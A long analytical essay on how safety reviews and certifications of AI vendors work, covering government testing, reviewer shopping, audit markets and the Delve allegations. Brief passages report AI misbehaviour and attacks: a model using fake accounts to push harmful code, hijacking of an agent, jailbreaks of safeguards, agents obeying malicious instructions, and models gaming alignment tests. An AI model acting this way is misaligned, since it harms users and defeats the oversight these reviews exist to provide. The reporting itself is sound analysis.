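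Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A published list of ways to get weapon advice from a model would help people who want to misuse it, and a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them. These are reasons to withhold the questions and the most dangerous answers, but they are weaker reasons to withhold a score and no reason to withhold the terms of a testing framework.

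### When every leading vendor takes part

Taking part in government testing could itself be a signal if safe vendors were more willing to do it. Suppose that 40% of vendors are safe, and that half of the safe vendors and a fifth of the unsafe ones let officials test their models. Then about 63% of participants are safe, compared with 29% of the rest. A hospital would have some reason to prefer a participant even if it never saw the test results. The situation may have been roughly like this in August 2024, when only two companies had testing agreements.

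Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI now all have agreements with CAISI, so a buyer comparing these five learns nothing from the agreements. This pooling outcome came about because joining requires little of a developer. It gives officials access to a model it has already built and gets private advice about the model's faults, and a careless developer can do this about as easily as a careful one.

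The agreements are even less useful for telling apart companies that build products on these models. If the hospital's two vendors both use Claude, both can advertise their products as "built on a government-tested model," and so can anyone else who pays for access to it.

Companies missing from a list are not necessarily less careful. Microsoft isn't among the accord's six signatories, but it has a testing agreement with CAISI. Nvidia signed the accord, though it is better known for its chips than for its models. A small developer may be missing because no one invited it. A buyer who treated the accord as a list of safe vendors would be relying mostly on who was present on September 29.

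The deadlines might eventually give buyers some information. Hiring an auditor by December 31 is easy, so meeting that deadline proves very little about a company. But if a company missed it after promising the White House to meet it, customers would have a reason to ask why.

### What a shared floor can still do

Supporters of these arrangements can reply that the purpose was always to make every leading vendor's products safer, not to help buyers tell the vendors apart. If every major developer has its models tested, and officials privately insist that it fix the worst faults, buyers benefit whichever developer they choose.

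OpenAI has reported that CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf, in 2025 and found two security flaws. Combined with a hijacking attack, the flaws could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The fix benefited every customer, whether or not they had heard of CAISI.

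In the worked example, suppose private testing makes a third of the unsafe vendors safe. The share of safe vendors rises from 40% to 60%, and the price of every agent rises from 64 to 76. The market is safer, but buyers still cannot tell vendors apart. Vendors that did nothing also receive 76, so sales give them no reason to make repairs, and the pressure to do so has to come from the officials.

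Officials have some means of applying pressure, such as the Defense Department's contracts of up to $200 million with leading developers. If a serious fault would lose a developer a $200 million contract, and testers had a 30% chance of finding it, the developer should be willing to spend up to $60 million to remove the fault beforehand. This incentive exists even if a buyer such as a hospital never hears about the test. A developer that sells nothing to the government has less to fear, and one whose product the military badly wants may doubt that officials would cancel its contract.

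A floor can also shut out the worst vendors, if buyers or governments refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't been tested. But officials can test only a limited number of models, so a requirement introduced now would exclude careful small developers still waiting to be tested, along with careless ones that had never asked. A floor is therefore a good argument for testing as public policy, but it gives vendors little reason to expect that taking part will win them customers.

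### What Britain publishes

AISI has shown that a government can publish unflattering findings about a named model and keep its access to the developer's models. Its August 2026 report on Mythos 5, the Claude model that used fake accounts to push harmful code, was among the most embarrassing outside reviews published about Anthropic. Three months later, Anthropic let AISI examine Mythos 5.2 before release. One case doesn't prove that every developer would do the same, since the testing is voluntary and a developer could quietly give less access next time.

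Findings like these are much more useful to a buyer than a list of participants. The buyer learns which model AISI tested, what it was asked to do, how often it misbehaved and whether its usual safeguards were on. The hospital's security staff could use the findings to decide what an agent may do without approval. They would still have to allow for the differences between the test and a billing office, and for AISI's primary focus on third-party harm.

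AISI doesn't always name the models it tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 unnamed models. In one comparison, experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, in two models released six months apart. It took them about 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second, which shows that developers can make real progress on safeguards. But buyers can't tell which models these were, so the result doesn't win customers for the developer of the better one or lose them for the developer of the worse one.

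International declarations are closer to the American accord than to AISI's reports. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. A careless company could sign that without changing anything. Google and Meta didn't sign, but six weeks earlier both had signed the American accord, which is firmer about outside review, so their absence is weak evidence that they object to being examined. The shared alerts might help buyers if signatories share them with customers as well as each other.

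### Foreign buyers and American access

For some customers, a vendor's closeness to a government is a drawback. Suppose a hospital in Munich learns that American officials may study a model for up to 30 days before its release, under terms that no outsider has read. The officials might find a flaw and tell the developer, which would benefit the hospital, or they might keep it secret and use it for spying. The secrecy that keeps American buyers from learning about the model's safety also keeps the hospital from ruling out spying.

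Cloud computing went through something similar after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that summer, 10% of respondents from outside the US said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider, and 56% said they were less likely to use one. The respondents were members who chose to answer at the height of the scandal. American providers went on to dominate the European market over the next decade. Some foreign customers evidently left or stayed away, but many more seem to have bought the service despite their worries.

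Gartner's 2025 survey found that where a vendor comes from still matters to many foreign buyers, but it doesn't show whether testing by CAISI makes them more or less wary. A buyer who already assumes that American companies cooperate with American intelligence may not care about one more agreement. Publishing the framework would be an easy way to reassure the others, which is a commercial argument for ARI's request.

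### Political favour and hostility

Buyers may also suspect that a government's opinion of a vendor reflects politics, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives them reason to. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products after it refused to drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord alongside Trump. Claude's safety may have changed in those seven months, but neither the government's actions against Anthropic nor the signing resulted from a safety test.

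The dispute also produced some of the only evidence of how customers respond to a government's verdict on an AI vendor. In March, Anthropic executives told a court that one partner had switched to a competing model, costing Anthropic an expected $100 million or more in revenue, and that talks worth about $180 million with financial companies had been disrupted. Anthropic was asking the court to lift the measures, so it had reason to stress its losses. Later that month, a judge in California temporarily blocked some of the measures.

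These customers probably hadn't concluded that Claude was unsafe. A company that sells to the Pentagon could lose its own contracts by using a blacklisted supplier, so it had reason to leave even if it thought the label was absurd. Anthropic's total revenue also grew very quickly that spring. A vendor can therefore lose particular deals because of official hostility, mostly with customers who depend on the same government.

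It is harder to measure whether buyers favour vendors that sign. There seems to be no published case of a customer choosing a vendor because it had signed the accord or a testing agreement with CAISI. The accord is only about two months old, and a buyer that preferred signatories could not use it to choose among the six.

### Reviews that nobody requested

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which hadn't asked for one. CAISI could test the models without DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

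The first of these findings concerns harm that falls on the buyer, and the hospital could use it directly. Oddly, under the American arrangements, developers who cooperate with CAISI can expect much of what it learns to stay private, while CAISI published the weaknesses, with figures, of a developer that never signed an agreement.

CAISI was hardly neutral. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the evaluation to warn that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Suppose a buyer initially thinks DeepSeek's models are equally likely to be much less secure than American ones or about as secure. If a neutral reviewer would publish a damning report 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, the buyer should be 90% sure after reading one that the models are much less secure. If a reviewer with a national interest would publish one 95% of the time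 in the first case and 60% in the second, the buyer should be only about 61% sure.

A sceptical buyer can check CAISI's findings against other tests instead of guessing at its motives, because the models are public. Cisco had already tested an earlier DeepSeek model in January 2025, and it failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts, which supports CAISI's general conclusion. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, failed on 96% of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26%. DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but how weak they looked depended a good deal on which American model they were compared with.

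The evaluation doesn't seem to have driven American companies away from Chinese models in general. About three weeks after its release, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and praised it as good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 the maker of Cursor, a popular American programming tool, acknowledged that it had built a new model on one from Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Neither company was using DeepSeek, and both may have run their own tests. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers also avoids sending data to China, the risk many buyers worry about most, but it still has to deal with hijacking, the risk CAISI measured.

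## How competition among reviewers can lower standards

DeepSeek had no say in who reviewed its models, but a vendor that wants a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate chooses its own reviewer from many competing firms. Competition usually gives customers more of what they want, and here the paying customer is the vendor. An unsafe vendor wants to pass, so reviewers competing for its business have a reason to be lenient.

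### What a race to the bottom requires

In a race to the bottom, reviewers loosen their standards one after another to win or keep clients, until a pass tells buyers very little. It requires three conditions:

1. Vendors choose their reviewers.
2. Reviewers earn more if they pass more vendors.
3. Buyers can't tell a strict reviewer's pass from a lax one's.

Suppose 100 vendors from the worked example, 40 safe and 60 unsafe, are spread evenly over ten equally strict reviewers. As before, safe vendors pass with probability 0.9 and unsafe ones with probability 0.3. If every vendor applies and failures stay secret, a vendor that passes has a 67% chance of being safe, and its agent sells for 80.

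Now one reviewer relaxes its test so that unsafe vendors pass with probability 0.8. Hospitals don't notice, but vendors do, and all the unsafe ones switch to that reviewer. The lax reviewer goes from 10 clients to 64, and each of the others drops from 10 to 4. Of the 84 vendors that now pass, 48 are unsafe, so a vendor that passes has only a 43% chance of being safe, and the price falls to 65.7. Safe vendors that stayed with strict reviewers get the lower price too. If the lax reviewer can handle the extra work, it does as much damage alone as all ten would by relaxing together. The other nine have lost most of their clients, so they have a strong reason to copy it.

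If vendors were randomly assigned to reviewers, the lax reviewer would keep its ten clients and gain nothing. It would pass two or three more unsafe vendors than before, and a vendor that passed anywhere in the market would still have a 63% chance of being safe.

If reviewers earned nothing extra from passing vendors, unsafe vendors who could choose their reviewer would still look for the easiest one, but no reviewer would have a financial reason to lower its standards. A salaried government tester is roughly in this position. A flat fee per review doesn't remove the financial reason, because a firm known for failing its clients will collect fewer fees.

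A lax reviewer also loses its advantage if hospitals know that it is lax. Safe vendors would avoid it, so hospitals would assume that its clients were unsafe and pay about 40 for their agents. Even an unsafe vendor would do better with a strict reviewer, where it has a 30% chance of selling for 80. In practice, a SOC 2 report names the audit firm, but few hospitals know which of several hundred accounting firms are strict.

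### Trying several reviewers

Reviewer shopping means choosing among reviewers, or trying several, to get the most favourable result. It can weaken a certificate even if no reviewer relaxes its test. This can happen when each attempt is independent of the last, the vendor stops when it passes, and buyers never hear about failures.

| Attempts allowed | Safe vendors that pass | Unsafe vendors that pass | Chance that a vendor with a pass is safe |
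|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 67% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 56% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 50% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 83% | 44% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 41% |

Safe vendors gain little from extra attempts at review because most pass the first time. Three attempts more than double an unsafe vendor's chance of passing, from 30% to about 66% (1 − 0.7³). If vendors can make ten attempts, a pass barely raises the buyer's estimate that a vendor is safe above the initial 40%.

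Shopping for a pass is also cheap for a vendor with many customers. If three attempts are normal, an agent sells for about 70 with a pass and 40 without one. An unsafe vendor has a 0.3 chance of passing on each attempt, so another attempt brings in 0.3 × 30 = 9 per customer on average. The earlier vendor with twenty customers paid 5 per customer for a review, so it should keep trying.

The damage comes from hiding failed reviews. A hospital that sees only a vendor's pass would put the chance that the vendor is safe at 50%, but if it knew the vendor had failed twice before passing, it should put the chance at about 4%.

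Real attempts are not fully independent. If every reviewer used the same attacks, an agent that failed one review would probably fail the next, and shopping for reviewers would help the vendor much less. A vendor may also fix its agent after the first failure and deserve its later pass. The table is more accurate when reviewers use different methods and the vendor changes nothing between reviews.

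### Two models of credit ratings

Economists have studied this problem most closely in credit ratings, where bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Many mortgage securities with top ratings collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Two later models explain inflated ratings differently.

In "Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity" (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp assume that every rating agency is honest, but that issuers can see several ratings and publish only the best, and that investors don't allow for this selection. Shopping for ratings isn't worth the cost for simple assets, because the agencies mostly agree. But their honest estimates of complex assets differ widely, so the best one is likely to be too high.

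Suppose an agent deserves a safety score of 60, and every reviewer is equally likely to score it too high or too low, by 2 points if the agent is simple and by 20 if it is complex. A vendor with a low first score has an even chance of a high score from a second reviewer, so another review gains it 2 points on average for the simple agent and 20 for the complex one. If a review costs as much as 3 points are worth, only the vendor of the complex agent will pay for another. If that vendor publishes its highest score, the published score averages 70 with two reviewers to choose from and 75 with three. Adding reviewers therefore moves the average published score further from the 60 the agent deserves, even when every reviewer is honest.

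"The Credit Ratings Game" (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, does not assume that rating agencies are honest. In its model, agencies know roughly how good an asset is and can overstate its quality. An agency that inflates a rating earns a fee now but loses future business if the asset fails and investors find out. An inflated rating is worth more when more investors take ratings at face value.

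Suppose an unsafe vendor has twenty hospitals as customers. A pass adds $34,800 a year to the price at each hospital that trusts it and nothing at those that suspect the reviewer. An undeserved pass is worth $69,600 to the vendor if two hospitals are trusting and $348,000 if ten are. The reviewer would lose $5 million in future business if it were exposed. At a 2% chance of exposure, its expected loss is $100,000, so the reviewer has no reason to sell the pass in the first case but can profit by selling it in the second. At a 10% chance, its expected loss would be $500,000, and it would refuse in both cases.

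Evidence from credit ratings supports the worry that competition lowers standards. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as the agency Fitch gained market share, the ratings of its two larger rivals rose and became worse at predicting default. John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang (2013) found that among complex securities with top ratings, those rated by both large agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers had merely been hiding bad ratings, the securities with two top ratings should have been safer. The result suggests that agencies were adjusting their ratings to match lenient competitors.

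Bolton and colleagues' model fits most reviews of AI vendors better. A SOC 2 report can take months, so it is easier for a vendor to ask other startups which auditor is lenient than to buy three reports and show customers the best one. Many buyers check only that the report exists, and careless auditors are rarely exposed because leaks can go unnoticed.

Skreta and Veldkamp's model is more useful for tests of the agent itself, because honest testers can get very different results from them. CAISI's results varied widely when it tried different attacks on the same agent. Vendors cannot yet shop among testers for AIUC-1, because AIUC runs all the technical tests, but they will be able to do so if rival certificates for agents appear.

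### The TRUSTe seal

Neither model shows how bad a weak certificate can get. Some of the best evidence comes from TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared TRUSTe's member list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each web form a different email address to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on separate virtual computers to check for spyware.

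Among about half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 without one (2.5%). A useful signal would be more common among trustworthy sites, but 0.17% of them had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. The pattern remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether it was commercial. It also held among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

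TRUSTe earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for rejecting one. It reported that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. The share of members that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This trend is somewhat uncertain because it assumes that sites that were untrustworthy at the end of the period had always been so. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so early members such as Microsoft gave the seal a good reputation that dubious sites could later exploit.

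TRUSTe (2006) responded to an earlier version of the study by saying that its own process was rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. It also objected to SiteAdvisor as a measure, and said that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out was on TRUSTe's list because of a database error. Edelman replies in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the error also covered at least six sister sites and lasted 17 months or longer. Even if all seven sites were among the 50 failures, removing them would leave 43 of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

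TRUSTe's objection to how the study judged sites is more serious. Its seal covered whether a site disclosed its privacy practices and followed them, so a site could qualify by disclosing that it shared addresses, even if its users then received large amounts of email. One certified site led to 485 messages a week. The study therefore shows that the seal didn't mean what many visitors probably thought, but not necessarily that TRUSTe broke its own rules. Edelman also disclosed in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. In 2014, however, TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped yearly rechecks more than 1,000 times.

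BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, did better on quality but worse in the market. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and examined them in detail. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy, though with so few sites, chance could explain the difference from the average. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants. A race to the bottom would produce this outcome, but so would a review too slow for most websites to bother with.

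### The allegations against Delve

A more recent case involves SOC 2 reports and Delve, which sells software that helps companies prepare for security reviews. Investors valued Delve at $300 million in 2025. Its customers included several AI vendors, such as Bland, which makes AI agents for phone calls, and 11x, which makes AI sales representatives.

On March 18, 2026, an anonymous writer accused the company Delve of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, describes a leaked spreadsheet that linked to 494 SOC 2 reports. The post alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, gave customers invented evidence such as board meeting minutes, and sent nearly all of its customers to two audit firms that approved the reports without real checks.

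Of the 494 reports, 493 contained the same stock sentence about security software. Several accounts repeated that these reports were nearly identical, but one shared sentence doesn't establish that, and honest reports can share stock sentences too.

The 259 Type II reports are harder to explain, because that kind of report should describe tests of what happened at a particular company. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that there had been no security incidents, significant staff changes or customer departures, so the auditor couldn't test the related controls. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word every time. If each company had a 95% chance of having no significant staff changes during its review period, the chance that all 259 had none would be less than two in a million.

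Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the allegations. Delve says it supplies only drafts and templates, and that independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final reports. It says customers may bring their own auditor, and that companies using a standard set of controls will naturally have similar reports. Its chief executive had told customers in December that the leaked files were drafts.

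Standard templates could explain identical lists of controls, but they explain identical test results less well, unless the auditors replaced those results before signing. Comparing the leaked drafts with the signed reports would show whether they did. The source also warrants some caution, because Sherry notes in *The Delve Scandal* that some people speculated the anonymous author had links to a competitor.

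Hills reports that Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, asked it to leave, with its chief executive citing a breakdown of trust. An investor's decision does not establish fraud, and no regulator, court or state accountancy board seems to have published a finding against Delve or its auditors. In August 2026, Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* (2026) still listed action by the state boards as an open question.

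The AICPA responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that an audit firm's work fails professional standards when its engagements are not designed around each client's risks and produce identical reports, sample sizes and tests. Accountants who inspect other firms' work will now look harder for this. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may pull about five SOC 2 engagements from different partners and compare them. The AICPA said its staff would begin contacting inspection leaders on June 1.

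The Delve case is more worrying for SOC 2 because Delve was not itself a reviewer. An auditor that fails one vendor risks losing one client, but an auditor that gets most of its work through a software platform could lose hundreds if it became known for failing the platform's customers. The platform also has a reason to prefer easy auditors, because it sells speed. The draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria described in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) would change what auditors look for but not how they get their clients.

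### What Delve's customers knew and wanted

DeepDelver presents the customers mainly as victims, but the author's own company had reason to doubt what Delve offered it. Delve first quoted the company $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. When the company mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. At $100 an hour, the testing alone would cost $20,000, so a customer that did the sum would have known it was unlikely to get everything Delve had offered.

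The company also adopted security policies that its staff knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. When a prospective customer sent a questionnaire, Delve's software answered that the company had undergone penetration testing and regularly practised restoring its backups, although it had done neither. DeepDelver writes that the staff kept quiet about this.

The company wanted to close sales, and for some sales the report was enough. Quite a few large buyers never looked at it; they "just tick some internal box". Others asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly. The report satisfied only the buyers who didn't read it, much as Bolton and colleagues' model would predict.

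One anonymous customer may not be typical, and others may have believed that Delve's software had automated the work. Still, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) similarly concluded from the allegations that the market had "prioritized speed over control effectiveness". Chio (2026) adds in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that some large technology companies appear to have accepted the reports when vetting their own suppliers. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking vendors, so it benefits if buyers stop trusting SOC 2.

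Customers reacted quickly once the accusations were public. Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software, said it had found gaps "between policy and implementation" and hired a rival of Delve. Bland hired an independent auditor, and 11x said it would change providers. Lovable, an AI coding company, said it had already left Delve in late 2025. Buyers might now recognise and question a report linked to Delve, so having one was no longer an advantage. A leak brought about this change after ordinary vetting by buyers had apparently failed to do so.

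### Getting the same result from a narrower review

A vendor can also get an easy pass from a strict and honest reviewer by asking for a narrower review. Suppose the hospital's billing agent has three parts, which read patients' records, issue refunds and answer messages. Each part is equally likely to make the agent fail the review. An unsafe agent passes a review of all three parts with probability 0.3, so it passes a review of one part with probability 0.67, because 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 is about 0.3. A safe agent passes the one-part review with probability 0.97. If every vendor submits only one part, a vendor with a pass has a 49% chance of being safe, almost the same as after three attempts at the full review.

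Nobody in this example lies, and the reviewer doesn't miss anything it agreed to look for. The vendor pays for one review instead of three and has no failures to hide. A reviewer that insists on seeing all three parts may lose the work to one that doesn't, so reviewers can compete on scope as well as leniency. The new AICPA inspections are less likely to catch this, because a report on one harmless product can be original, carefully tested and accurate.

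TRUSTe had this problem as well. A reader's comment beneath its 2006 reply quotes an earlier statement in which its chief executive, Bob Lewin, defended the software company RealNetworks. Lewin said the issue was outside the programme's scope because RealNetworks had collected users' information through its software, not its website. A visitor who saw the seal had no easy way of knowing this.

A buyer who reads the report can see the review's scope, but the report wouldn't show that the auditor was lenient or that the vendor had failed another auditor's review. If the buyer doesn't check the scope, a narrow review will help the vendor as much as a broad one.

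### Who may audit under the White House accord

The White House accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), so each of the six signatories can pick its own reviewer. Customers have no right to see the report, so they may be unable to tell a demanding audit from an easy one.

Two people from the audit business have complained about this. Desai objects that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan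 of A-LIGN, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them.

Both have a commercial interest, since A-LIGN and Schellman, which Desai runs, sell such audits. Rules about qualifications would exclude some of their cheaper competitors, perhaps including some good ones. But that doesn't make the complaint wrong. In the example with ten reviewers, the nine strict firms lost more than half their clients to the lax one, so we would expect careful auditors to object first.

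The same gap exists outside the accord. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) points out that an Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't yet exist.

Defining who is qualified would probably help less than the two auditors suggest. SOC 2 auditors must already be licensed accountants, follow independence rules and have their firms peer reviewed, yet the AICPA still had to warn about identical reports. Those rules let vendors choose their auditors and don't require buyers to read the reports. The first audits under the accord may still be fairly honest, because its signatories are under more scrutiny than a typical startup and an auditor that missed a serious fault at OpenAI or Google could do lasting damage to its reputation. However, the companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards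 for their own controls, so a company could choose an accommodating auditor and then agree with it on what to examine.

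## What can make review standards rise

A company that signed the White House accord could also hire the strictest auditor it can find and publish the whole report. It would have a commercial reason to do this if customers rewarded the company for it. In a race to the top, vendors gain by meeting a stricter standard than their rivals, and buyers can see that it is stricter.

Whether competition among reviewers raises or lowers standards depends on whether buyers can tell which reviewers are stricter. Suppose one of the ten equally strict reviewers from the earlier example tightens its test, so that unsafe vendors pass with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. About 86% of its clients that pass are now safe. If hospitals know about the change, they will pay $91,400 for an agent with its pass, compared with $80,000 for one with a pass from another reviewer, and safe vendors will move to it. If hospitals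 don't know, agents with its pass will still sell for $80,000, and it will lose its unsafe clients to easier reviewers.

### Making leniency expensive for the reviewer

A reviewer that would lose a client by failing it has to weigh the fee against the risk of being caught. Honesty pays if

chance of detection × penalty > fee.

With a fee of $50,000 and a 2% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million for the expected loss to outweigh the fee. The penalty can be a fine, a lost licence or lost future business, but a small audit firm may not have $2.5 million to lose. In that case, raising the chance of detection is more practical than raising the penalty. With a 20% chance of detection, a penalty of just over $250,000 is enough.

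The condition is harder to meet for an auditor that depends on a compliance platform like Delve. If the platform would withdraw 40 clients after the auditor failed one, the auditor stands to lose $2 million in fees. With a 2% chance of detection, the penalty for a dishonest pass would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh that loss.

The best evidence that such incentives matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Auditors and plants said that, despite these rules, a report could cost as little as $200 to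 $300, considerably less than taking the measurements properly.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In each region they randomly chose half of the plants, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

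Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement came at least partly from changing auditors' incentives, not just from replacing dishonest auditors. Pollution at the plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

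The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat visits, or the repeat visits without random assignment. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself in the second year. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

One obstacle to copying the system for AI is that reviews are harder to recheck. A second engineer can measure pollution from the same pipe, but two competent testers can get very different results from the same agent, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that the first tester was lenient. The second tester would need a record of the first one's attacks and the same version of the agent with the same settings. Even then, a check might miss half of the undeserved passes. At that rate, a certifier that rechecked 20% of reviews would have a 10%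 chance of detecting an undeserved pass, and a penalty above $500,000 would be enough to deter a reviewer with a $50,000 fee at stake.

The other obstacle is that vendors would have to give up choosing their reviewers. Gujarat's regulator could impose assigned reviewers on plants because it could close them or cut off their water and electricity. Nobody has comparable power over most AI vendors, but a certifier could let vendors choose to have their reviewers assigned. Unsafe vendors hoping for a lenient reviewer would have the most reason to refuse, so buyers could treat a vendor's acceptance as some evidence of safety.

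### Grades instead of a single pass

Honest reviewers don't help buyers choose if nearly every vendor passes. In the late market described earlier, 95% of safe vendors and 80% of unsafe ones held a certificate, and a certified agent sold for $66,500. Suppose the certifier adds a higher grade that 60% of safe vendors and 10% of unsafe ones can reach.

| Result | Share of all vendors | Chance that the vendor is safe | Price |
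|---|---|---|---|
| Higher grade | 30% | 80% | $88,000 |
| Ordinary pass only | 56% | 25% | $55,000 |
| No certificate | 14% | 14% | $48,600 |

A higher grade lets hospitals tell certified vendors apart and gives vendors a reason to improve after they pass. If that grade also becomes common, the certifier can add another. But a certifier that depends on vendors' fees may be reluctant to introduce higher grades, because the price of agents would fall by $11,500 for 56% of vendors and rise for only 30%.

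Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale of this kind for developers of the most advanced models. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. It corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for advanced AI in general.
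- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still less on trust. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** involves continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

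The levels describe how much confidence an audit can support, not how well the developer did, so a buyer would still need to read the conclusions of an AAL-2 audit. But developers that can now just call themselves "independently audited" would have to say how deep the audit went, which would make it harder to pass off a narrow review as a broad one. A developer with more to hide should also be less willing to let an auditor see its records and interview its staff.

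Alongside the levels, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, people to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an audit's findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example because the model has changed. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which could all gain work from such a system.

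Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Good results on alignment tests may only show that a model has learned to game them. So even an auditor with excellent access would have nothing definite to check. This is a serious problem for the risks that concern Cotra, but a smaller one for the hospital's billing agent, because a tester can count how many attacks get it to reveal a patient's balance.

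### What happened when eBay raised the bar

A certifier can also keep a single certificate and make it harder to get. eBay did this in 2009, when it replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that had stricter requirements. In "Certification, Reputation and Entry" (2018), Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi, Giancarlo Spagnolo and Steven Tadelis compared product categories where many sellers lost their badge with categories where few did. More new sellers entered the categories where many had lost the badge. The newcomers' quality also varied more, with more very good and very poor sellers among them.

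The earlier scale of safety scores from 0 to 100 helps explain this odd combination. If the pass mark is 20 and buyers pay $1,000 a point, certified agents sell for $60,000 and uncertified ones for $10,000. Raising the mark to 60 increases both prices by $20,000, to $80,000 and $30,000, because vendors scoring between 20 and 60 move from the bottom of the certified group to the top of the uncertified group, which raises both averages. Vendors that score 90 or 10 each gain $20,000, but one that scores 50 loses $30,000 because it is no longer certified.

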